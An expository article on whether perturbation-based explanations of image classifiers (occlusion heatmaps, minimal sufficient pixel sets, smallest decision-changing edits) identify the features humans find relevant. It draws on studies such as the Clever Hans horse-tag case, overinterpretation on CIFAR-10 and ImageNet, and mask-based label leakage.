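# Do Perturbation Explanations of Image Classifiers Find the Features Humans Consider Relevant?

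## What perturbation explanations measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "car". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters set during training on labelled photographs, and it is hard to tell from these parameters why a given photograph was put in a given class. Perturbation methods instead alter the picture, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. If altering some pixels changes the output, the method counts those pixels as relevant to the decision.

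People who consult such explanations usually also expect the marked pixels to be the ones a person would point to, such as the horse's head rather than the fence behind it. How far does that expectation hold, and when it fails, is the explanation or the classifier at fault?

### Pixels, scores and a grey square

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. We write the list as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), with every value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that gives each class c a score f_c(x). In many classifiers the scores are non-negative and sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott,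 Law and Russell, 2019) also uses the margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the others. The decision changes when the margin drops below zero.

Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a score of 0.90 for "dog". Covering the dog's head with a grey square lowers the score to 0.35, but covering a patch of grass with the same square lowers it only to 0.89. So the head mattered to this decision and that patch of grass hardly did. Repeating this at every position and colouring each one by the size of the fall produces a heatmap, a picture that shows a relevance score for each pixel or region.

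Even this small procedure involves choices, such as the size and colour of the square. Few training photographs show a dog with a grey square over its head, so some of the fall in the score may come from the strangeness of the altered picture rather than the loss of the head. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, caution that a perturbation result holds only for the particular pixels altered and the way they were altered. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method that divides a score among input features relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

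### Three meanings of "relevant"

Much of the confusion about heatmaps comes from mixing up three senses in which a feature of an image can be relevant. A feature is model-relevant if the classifier's output depends on it. A feature can also be relevant because it carries information about the true label, so that knowing it alone would help someone guess the label. Finally, a feature is human-relevant if people use it, or say they use it, to recognise what the picture shows.

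*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image patterns statistically and separates the classes with a linear rule. They had similar average precision on horses, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. But a heatmap made by tracing the score backwards through the model, rather than by altering pixels, showed that the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" was in the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

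The researchers then checked this by editing pixels. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and it returned "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

The tag was model-relevant for one classifier but not for the other. It was informative about the label, but only within this collection of photographs. It was not human-relevant, since the benchmark had been widely used for years before anyone noticed the tags. The horses were both informative and human-relevant, yet their pixels received little of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance.

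Larger models trained on far more data had a similar problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to text, and found that it judged two garbage trucks similar partly because both images had a printed logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every image. Two other pretrained models in the study relied on the truck instead. Which shortcut a model learns seems to depend on the training procedure as well as the photographs.

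The classifiers in these examples depended on something that was informative in their training data, but a classifier can also depend on a feature that is uninformative on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Let Y be the label, let X₂ be a nuisance variable unrelated to Y, and let the measurement be X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model computes x₁ + x₂, because (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y. Knowing X₂ alone doesn't help predict Y, but the model needs it to cancel the disturbance in X₁. If x₂ rises by one while x₁ stays the same, the output rises by one, so a perturbation method marks x₂ as relevant. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and in photographs the lighting or the weather can be one. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight tissue with no link to cancer may reject a model that was properly using that tissue to correct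 its reading of the rest of the scan.

An explanation can also credit information that the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then divided credit among the features with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Body mass index got no credit when the calculation replaced missing features without regard to the known ones, but it got some when the calculation filled them in with values the known features made likely, because body mass index correlates with inputs the model uses. Chen and colleagues call the first result "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and think the choice depends on who is asking. A refused loan applicant wants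 to know about the bank's model, while a biologist looking for genes that affect drug response wants to know about the data. Painting pixels grey without regard to their surroundings gives answers about the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the faithfulness and the plausibility of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, which for a heatmap depends mostly on how well it agrees with what they expect or judge relevant. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images.

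Faithfulness depends on how an explanation relates to the classifier, while plausibility depends on how it relates to an audience, so a method can have one without the other. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility varies with what the particular user knows and is inclined to believe. A program that outlined the largest animal in every photograph, without ever running the classifier, would produce very plausible heatmaps that contained no information about the classifier. Sarpong and Commey recount a similar case from an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on guided backpropagation, a heatmap method that uses the network's gradients. The heatmaps looked much the same after the experimenters replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones. The heatmap on the copyright tag is the opposite case, because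 it is faithful but looks absurd to anyone expecting it to highlight a horse.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not have needed the explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in legal settings, such as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending.

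Perturbation methods have an advantage in faithfulness because they record the classifier's actual responses. If 5% of the pixels, with grey everywhere else, still yield "horse", those pixels are enough for that output. But the result comes from a mostly grey picture and may not explain the decision on the full photograph. A common test of faithfulness is also partly circular when applied to these methods. It erases the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes, which is itself a perturbation. Methods that search for pixels whose removal changes the decision should be expected to do well on it.

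### Sparse and dense changes

Perturbation methods differ a great deal in how many pixels they touch. To measure this, let δ = x′ − x be the difference between the altered image x′ and the original. Four measures of its size, known as norms (although l0 is not strictly a norm), recur throughout the literature:

- **l0**: ‖δ‖₀ = #{i : δᵢ ≠ 0} counts how many values changed, whatever the amount.
- **l1**: ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ| adds up the sizes of all the changes.
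- **l2**: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- **l-infinity**: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| is the largest change to any single value.

For colour images some authors count whole pixels in l0, and others count the three colour values separately.

The relative size of two edits can depend heavily on the norm. Turning five black pixels white in the 224 by 224 photograph changes 15 values by 1 each, so l0 is 15, l1 is 15, l2 is about 3.9 and l-infinity is 1. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.01, which few people would notice, also gives an l2 of about 3.9, but l0 is 150,528, l1 is about 1,505 and l-infinity is 0.01. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, notes this property of l2, which can stay small while many pixels change slightly.

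The choice of norm therefore largely determines which pixels a search will pick. For small changes, the score responds roughly in proportion to each δᵢ, with a different slope for each value. Under a fixed l1 limit, the search changes the score most by altering only the value with the steepest slope, moving to the next when that one reaches 0 or 1. Under an l-infinity limit, the best change shifts every value by the full amount allowed, and under an l2 limit, it is spread over all the values in proportion to their slopes. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) saw this on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, where l1 pushed isolated pixels to unnatural colours and l2 altered the background along with the object.

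A sparse perturbation keeps or changes only a small fraction of the pixels, while a dense one changes most or all of them, usually by small amounts. A method that preserves 5% of an image and paints the rest grey counts as sparse, despite its large l0 distance from the original, because the explanation consists of the few pixels that remain.

### Sufficient, necessary, or the smallest change

Methods also differ in whether they test if a set of pixels, S, is sufficient or necessary for the classifier's decision. To test sufficiency, a method keeps S, fills the rest of the image with a replacement value, such as grey or blur, and checks whether the decision stays the same. To test necessity, it replaces only S and checks whether the decision changes. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both properties formally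 and require S to be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it would do. They call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same concepts.

The tests for sufficiency and necessity can give different results for the same picture. In a photograph of two horses, either horse may be sufficient for the label "horse" while neither is necessary. Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also change the label. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a standard network, ResNet50, to return "ladybug", as it did for the whole photograph. Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt".

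The horse study includes both tests under other names. Cutting out the copyright tag tested whether it was necessary, and pasting it onto the sports car picture came close to testing whether it was sufficient. The car picture served as the replacement value in the second test, and Kelly and Chockler's definitions explicitly allow using a second image this way.

The remaining question is what is the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Formally, this is the δ with the least norm such that x + δ falls in a different class. The search determines both where to change the image and what to put there, so no replacement value has to be chosen, but the result depends on the choice of norm. Outside vision, such explanations are familiar as counterfactuals. Elliott and colleagues give the example of a bank telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have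 secured the loan. They point out that for images, the same definition describes an adversarial perturbation, a small and often invisible change that makes a classifier misclassify the image. In practice, the smallest edit that changes the classification of a bird picture often does not alter the bird.

### Where a mismatch can come from

If a heatmap for "horse" highlights the fence, the explanation method may be responsible. A search for the smallest l2 change may alter the background regardless of what the classifier normally relies on, and a search for a minimal sufficient set may stop at a few odd pixels because they happen to be enough. Different methods can also produce different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations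 was below 0.5.

The heatmap may also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. A grey patch adds its own edges and shape, and the classifier may be responding to those. If so, blurring the region or filling it with generated scenery would have highlighted a different part of the image.

Or the heatmap may be right, and the classifier may depend on the fence. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many of the benchmark's horse pictures came from show-jumping events and that the Fisher vector classifier took the hurdles as evidence for "horse".

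All three would produce much the same picture, so comparing that picture with what people marked cannot distinguish them. There is also a more general argument that querying a classifier, however many times, cannot establish what is relevant to humans. But an experimenter can hold two of the three fixed and vary the other, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they gave the same horse photographs to two different classifiers.

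## Keeping the fewest pixels that preserve the decision

One way to find which pixels a classifier needs is to remove as many as possible without changing its decision. The remaining pixels are a minimal sufficient set. In photographs, these sets are often unrecognisable to people, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the classifier and how much to the search method.

### Removing pixels one at a time

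Choose a threshold τ, such as 0.99. Let S be a set of pixels, and let x_S be the image in which the pixels in S keep their original values and all the others take a replacement value. Let f be the score of the class that the classifier chose for the full image. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a set S with two properties:

- f(x_S) ≥ τ, so the pixels in S are enough for the decision.
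- f(x_S′) < τ for every smaller set S′ inside S, so S contains nothing superfluous.

As the replacement value they use each pixel's average over the dataset, since an average picture should give little evidence for any class.

An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, far too many to check. The method therefore removes pixels greedily, which statisticians call backward selection:

1. Start with the full image.
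2. Blank each remaining pixel in turn, record the score, and put the pixel back.
3. Permanently blank the pixel whose loss left the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels remain, keeping a list of the order of removal.
5. Starting from the blank image, restore pixels in reverse order until the score reaches τ.

Removal continues after the score first drops below τ because the score can recover. Suppose an image has eight patches and τ is 0.90. The score is 0.97 with all eight patches, 0.95 with seven, 0.88 with six, 0.93 with five, 0.94 with four, 0.92 with three and 0.60 with two. Stopping at the first drop below 0.90 would leave seven patches, whereas restoring patches to the blank image reaches 0.92 with three.

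Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single pixel from the resulting set takes the score below τ. This is slightly weaker than their definition, because dropping several pixels together might still leave a sufficient set. Removing pixels in a different order might also have led to a smaller set.

Backward selection takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a 32 by 32 image and would take about four billion for a 299 by 299 ImageNet photograph. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, which estimates how blanking each pixel would change the score, for all pixels at once. The algorithm blanks the 100 pixels whose removal should lower the score least, recomputes the gradient on the altered image and repeats,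 so the ImageNet photograph needs only about 900 gradient computations. It then restores the batches in reverse order until the score reaches τ.

The final set is certain to be sufficient, because the algorithm checks it on the classifier. But it may include unnecessary pixels, since a gradient only describes the effect of small changes and the algorithm restores pixels 100 at a time.

### Confident decisions from a few dozen pixels

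The 2020 paper applied both versions to the standard networks of the time. It used the one-pixel-at-a-time version on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and ship. With τ at 0.99, the pixel sets for three convolutional networks (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. People could not make sense of these sets. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier assigns high confidence to a class based on pixels that contain no feature a person would recognise.

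Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.99 may be easy to reach. To check this, the researchers rescaled the scores to match the networks' actual accuracy. The pixel sets grew only to 2.9% and 3.5% of the image for the two ResNets. For VGG16 they grew to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached the threshold.

They then kept only the 5% of pixels in each test image, about 51, that backward selection removed last. The networks classified the images almost as accurately from these pixels as from the full photographs. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8% with these pixels and 95.2% with the full photographs. On average, all three networks were slightly more confident with these pixels. The networks did no better than guessing when given a random 5% of the pixels.

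Four people classified 100 of the images at three levels of masking. They were right 19.2% of the time when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people score roughly 94% on the unmasked photographs. The researchers suspect that people beat chance at 5% because of colour, since blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

The sample of four people is small, but the gap is very large. Neither the people nor the networks had practised on masked pictures. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the people, because the search picked the 5% of pixels that best preserved a network's score, rather than the 5% that would best help a person.

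On ImageNet, the gradient version needed an average of 9.1% of the image to keep the Inception v3 network at a score of 0.90. The average ranged by class from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". For one pizza, the kept pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were all sky. Across 1,000 images, the kept pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

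Their own results on CIFAR-10 give some reason to doubt this. ResNet20's pixels had gathered along the bottom border because of how the search broke ties between equally dispensable pixels. When the researchers broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. The gradient version also produced sets near the edges on CIFAR-10 where the original version had not. Only the gradient version is practical on ImageNet, so the search may account for some of the border pixels there too. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every set is sufficient for the decision whichever search finds it, but the network may use the pizza just as much as the border pixels when the pizza is visible.

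The subsets also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. Accuracy on the same subsets was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting values, 27.5% for VGG16 and 29.2% for ResNet20. These figures are well above the 10% for random pixels, so the subsets contain some information that the other networks can use, but most of what made them sufficient was specific to one trained network. Averaging the outputs of several networks led to larger subsets, presumably because the pixels had to be sufficient for several networks at once. Training with randomly deleted pixels also led to larger subsets.

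Backward selection can produce pixel sets that people recognise. When Carter and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits in a 2018 paper, the sets for "4" showed pen strokes, including a pair of parallel slanted lines that occurs in no other digit. So the search does not scatter pixels on every kind of image, though a white stroke on a black field is much simpler than a photograph.

### Do the pixels carry real information, or just the answer?

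The search keeps pixels that preserve the score, so the high accuracy on the 5% subsets is partly a result of how the pixels were chosen. It cannot show whether the pixels carry general information about the class or merely trigger a quirk of one network.

To test whether the 5% pixel subsets only exploited quirks of the old network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the subsets from the training images, then tested them on the subsets from the test images. If the subsets only exploited such quirks, a new network should learn little from them that applies to other images. For comparison, they trained other networks on a random 5% of each image's pixels.

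| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The new network could have a different architecture from the network that selected the pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy after training on only the selected 10% of each image's pixels, compared with 77.2% for the standard version on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that these subsets are valid statistical signals in the benchmarks, which a network can use to do well without learning what the objects look like.

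The main objection is that the positions of the selected pixels may reveal the correct class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with the task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation method marks pixels on the object's side. A new network trained on images with those pixels masked out can solve the task by detecting which side is blank, regardless of the values of the remaining pixels.

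They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a newly trained network can become. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values give about the class once the mask is known, the only part such a test should measure. The second term is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third term offsets the second, but it disappears when the mask can be worked out from the filled image. A fixed replacement value makes the mask easy to work out, because the removed pixels are the ones with exactly that value.

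Masks can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Their masks came from two gradient-based heatmap methods, so the figure does not directly apply to backward selection. But the 2020 subsets may have a similar leak, because they also had a fixed fill and their masks came from a search aimed at a particular class.

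Carter and colleagues do not report training a network on their masks alone, which would have been the direct check, but their cross-architecture results suggest a leak. ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate when trained and tested on full images, and 94.9% accurate when trained and tested on the subsets that ResNet18 selected. A twentieth of a photograph cannot contain more information about the class than the whole photograph, but the choice of pixels can carry information about ResNet18's prediction, which is right about 95% of the time. Accuracy depended on which network had selected the pixels and hardly at all on which one was trained on them. All three architectures scored 94.9% or 95.0% on ResNet18's subsets and about 92.5% on ResNet20's.

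The traces need not be in the mask's shape. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that selecting features in favour of a class also removes the evidence against it. In their example, leaving "denies" out of a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. They prove that if the selection uses the true label, the selected features can predict the label better than all the features together. Carter and colleagues avoided this by using the predicted class. An ideal predictor then gains nothing on average, though ResNet20 could still improve because it is not ideal and can benefit from a better network's answer. But the predicted class can look more likely than it is, which fits the networks' extra confidence on the 5% subsets.

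Two of the findings do not depend on the retraining test with selected pixels:

- The original networks gave the same class with 99% confidence when all but a few dozen pixels were blank. They had never trained on masked images, so they had no chance to learn a code hidden in the masks.
- Random subsets contain real information about the class. Their positions are unrelated to the image, so they cannot leak the label, yet networks trained on them reached 50% to 54% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, Inception v3 reached 64.5% on a random 10% of the pixels.

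The random subsets don't show that the information is meaningless to people, though. Carter and colleagues did not ask anyone to classify them, and a tenth of the pixels spread evenly over a large photograph may well be recognisable. The weakest claim seems to be that the selected 5% contain nearly all the information a network needs. On CIFAR-10, the leak could account for much of the 40-point gap between random and selected pixels. On ImageNet, the gap for Inception v3 is only 7 points. When the correct class only has to be among the network's top five guesses, random pixels give higher accuracy (85.4%) than selected ones (83.7%). This would make sense if selection mostly passes on one network's first choice.

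Later researchers have proposed ways to avoid the problem. Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to recover. Jethani and colleagues use a single evaluation network trained on randomly masked images, so the network cannot adapt to the masks of any one selection method. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal test: a selection method leaks if knowing that it chose those features changes the probability of the label beyond what the feature values justify. The problem remains unsolved for methods that train a selecting network and a predicting network together. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that two well-known methods of this kind, L2X and INVASE, can leak in more situations than earlier work described.

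### A causal search, and what it finds in larger models

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same problem through the theory of actual causality, which defines when one event caused another. Each pixel is a variable with two values, visible or masked. The outcome is 1 if the classifier still returns the original class and 0 otherwise. An explanation is again a minimal sufficient set, here of pixels. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) derives this definition from the general definition of a causal explanation by assuming that pixels do not cause one another. Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that covering one part of a photograph leaves the rest unchanged.

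The tool ReX divides the image into four parts at random and runs the classifier on every combination of visible and masked parts. Parts that often appear in combinations that keep the original class receive more "responsibility", a measure of causal influence. ReX then subdivides the parts in the successful combinations and tests again. By default, it repeats this from 20 random starting divisions, which gives every pixel a responsibility score. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest scores, until the classifier gives the original class again. ReX needs only the classifier's top class, not its gradients. The resulting pixel sets average 3% to 5% of the image. Like those from backward selection, they are sufficient but only approximately minimal.

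Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 models from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The largest model had over a billion parameters. Each range below covers the three models in a family. They measured accuracy on the 500 photographs that had labels.

| Family | Average set size, share of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
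| ConvNext-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The sets also differed in location. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. Average overlap between the best models of each family ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. On a photograph of a seashell, most of the models' sets clustered on the upper part of the shell, while ResNet152's was elsewhere. This low overlap between much larger and more accurate networks resembles the poor transfer between small networks in 2020.

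Kelly and colleagues report that larger models tend to have smaller pixel sets, and suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting. But one of the two ViT Huge models needed 15.6% of the image, while the smaller ViT Large needed only 9.9%. The model families also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause. The paper also discusses another explanation, that some models tolerate strange inputs better. ReX replaces pixels with zeros by default, so nearly every image it tests is out-of-distribution. A model that handles blanked images well will keep its decision with fewer pixels, even if it uses much more of an ordinary photograph. The models with the smallest sets were also among the most accurate, which fits this explanation at least as well as overfitting.

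Carter and colleagues found that sufficient pixel sets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that they were larger, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image. The two studies used different models and photographs, and they also defined "sufficient" differently. Carter and colleagues require a fixed level of confidence, while ReX requires only that the class rank first, whatever its score.

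In 2025, Kelly and Chockler added confidence to their definitions of sufficient, necessary and complete sets. They call a set δ-confident if the resulting score is at least δ times the original. ResNet50 classified one photograph as "washbasin" with a score of 0.60. A very small set of pixels was sufficient for that class, but its score was only 0.04. A larger set that was complete, meaning both sufficient and necessary, scored 0.76, higher than the full image, and masking it changed the class to "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.60 exactly took 82% of the image, because the extra pixels were needed to lower the score again.

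Averaged over three models and three datasets, a sufficient set covered about 4% of the image, and a complete set that preserved the original confidence covered about 53%. Either set could reasonably be called the pixels responsible for the decision.

An ordinary sufficient set guarantees the decision only against one particular blank background. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter version, which must preserve the class in every context under consideration, such as every partial masking of the rest of the image. The small ladybug set described earlier fails this test, because uncovering a few more pixels changed the class from ladybug to newt.

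### One image, several sufficient sets

An image may have more than one minimal sufficient set, even when the classifier, the replacement value and the threshold are all fixed. Carter and colleagues gave a simple reason in 2018. Suppose a classifier has one detector for horses' heads and another for horses' legs, and its score is the higher of the two. If both detectors respond strongly, the head and the legs are each a minimal sufficient set. If the score is instead the lower of the two, neither part is enough alone, so the only minimal sufficient set contains both. Real networks are more complicated, but they can behave in either way, and even a classifier that takes only two pixels as input can have two minimal sufficient sets.

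Their method looks for alternatives by masking each set it finds and searching the remaining pixels, until the pixels left can no longer reach the threshold. The sets it finds never overlap, so it misses alternatives that share pixels with an earlier set.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have more than one such set. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and used beam search, which extends several promising combinations at once, to find minimal combinations that kept at least 90% of the original score. For about 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. In one picture of a goldfinch, each of three different regions was enough on its own for the classifier to confidently predict "goldfinch".

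With the widest search, about 18% of the photographs had at least two sufficient combinations with no patch in common. Allowing them to share one patch raised this to 31%. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a similar figure, about 30%, for 5,000 photographs. These are probably underestimates, since a beam search can miss combinations and coarse patches hide differences between individual pixels. But Kelly and colleagues object that the 90% rule is too lenient when the original score is low, because a combination can then pass even when another class scores higher.

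How often this happens also depends on the kind of image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports that none of its brain scans or skin photographs had more than one explanation. For ordinary photographs, some researchers now routinely collect several sets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), for example, gathers as many as its beam search can find for each image.

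The phrase "the relevant pixels" is misleading if an image has several minimal sufficient sets. A heatmap that shows only the goldfinch's head correctly identifies the head as enough, but a reader may wrongly infer that the classifier ignored the wing, or that covering the head would change the decision. Similarly, background bamboo and the panda's face may each be enough for "giant panda", and the search may have found the bamboo first. One would have to mask the bamboo and search again before concluding that the classifier ignores the face.

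## Changing a few pixels or all of them to alter the decision

A minimal sufficient set shows which pixels can preserve a decision. The opposite approach is to look for the smallest change that alters the decision and treat the changed pixels as the relevant ones.

### One classifier, three explanations

Let k(x) be the class that the classifier chooses for image x. The task is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

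The two conditions require a new decision and a valid picture. They leave the choice of norm open.

Suppose a classifier takes three-pixel images, and its margin rises by 3, 2 and 1 for each unit added to the first, second and third pixel. The margin for one image is 6, and we ignore the limits on pixel values for now. Lowering the pixels by a, b and c reduces the margin by 3a + 2b + c, so the image reaches the decision boundary when 3a + 2b + c = 6.

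The l1 norm puts the whole change on the pixel where it has the most effect, so here the first pixel falls by 2. The l2 norm spreads the change in proportion to the weights, so the pixels fall by 3t, 2t and t, where 14t = 6 and t is about 0.43. The l-infinity norm changes every pixel equally, so all three fall by 1.

| Norm minimised | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Size in l1 | Size in l2 | Size in l-infinity |
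|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| l2 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.57 | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

Each solution is the smallest by its own norm but larger than necessary by the other two. A heatmap of the l1 solution would mark one pixel, while a heatmap of the l-infinity solution would mark all three equally, even though the classifier is the same. Minimizing the l0 count doesn't single out one solution either, because lowering only the first pixel by 2, only the second by 3 or only the third by 6 would change the decision.

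One argument for preferring l2 comes from *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019). The smallest change leads straight to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie. They argue that features with a large share in this change must also have contributed a lot to the original classification. They tested this on synthetic data with two features, comparing their results with those of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's responses near the input. The two methods gave nearly identical explanations for the vast majority of points.

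This agreement is expected, because LIME reports the weights of a linear model and the smallest l2 change is proportional to those weights. An l1 search would have changed only one of the two features at most points. The argument about contributions is also too strong. If the first pixel in the example had a value of 0, it would add nothing to the score, yet the l2 solution would still change it the most. The smallest change measures how sensitive the decision is to each pixel rather than how much each pixel contributed.

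Showing only the largest parts of a dense change is also risky. In the example, keeping just the 1.29 change to the first pixel removes 3.9 of the margin of 6, so the decision stays the same. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in real networks in *Structured Adversarial Attack*. They took changes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard l2 method, and kept only as many altered values as their own sparser method used. Only 6.7% of the trimmed changes still worked. A heatmap that shows only the largest parts of a dense change can therefore leave out most of what altered the decision.

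### Searching for the fewest pixels

People who want a short explanation would presumably prefer the l0 solution, the fewest pixels whose change alters the decision. For a linear classifier this is easy to find: rank the pixels by how far each can move the margin, then change them in that order until the decision changes. In a neural network the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so a ranking isn't reliable. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, and an exhaustive search would also have to try different values for the pixels in each set. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

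Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, replace l0 with l1 and treat the decision boundary as flat near the image. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Use a fast l2 method to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Compute the slopes of the two competing class scores there. The differences between them give each pixel value a weight, as in the three-pixel example.
3. Change the value with the largest weight until the image reaches the flat approximation of the boundary. If the value hits its limit first, move on to the next largest weight.
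4. Run the real classifier. If the decision is still the same, repeat from the altered image.

An earlier l1 method that ignored the limits in step 3 changed the decision of the network VGG-16 on almost every image by altering 0.037% of the pixels. But many of the new values were impossible colours, and after Modas and colleagues clipped them to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

The limits also affect which pixels appear in the explanation. Suppose no pixel in the three-pixel example can fall by more than 1.5. Lowering the first pixel by 1.5 removes 4.5 of the margin, and lowering the second by 0.75 removes the remaining 1.5. The second pixel is now part of the explanation only because the first could not fall any further. Similarly, a pixel that would have to be darkened to change the decision will not be highlighted if it is already black, however large its weight.

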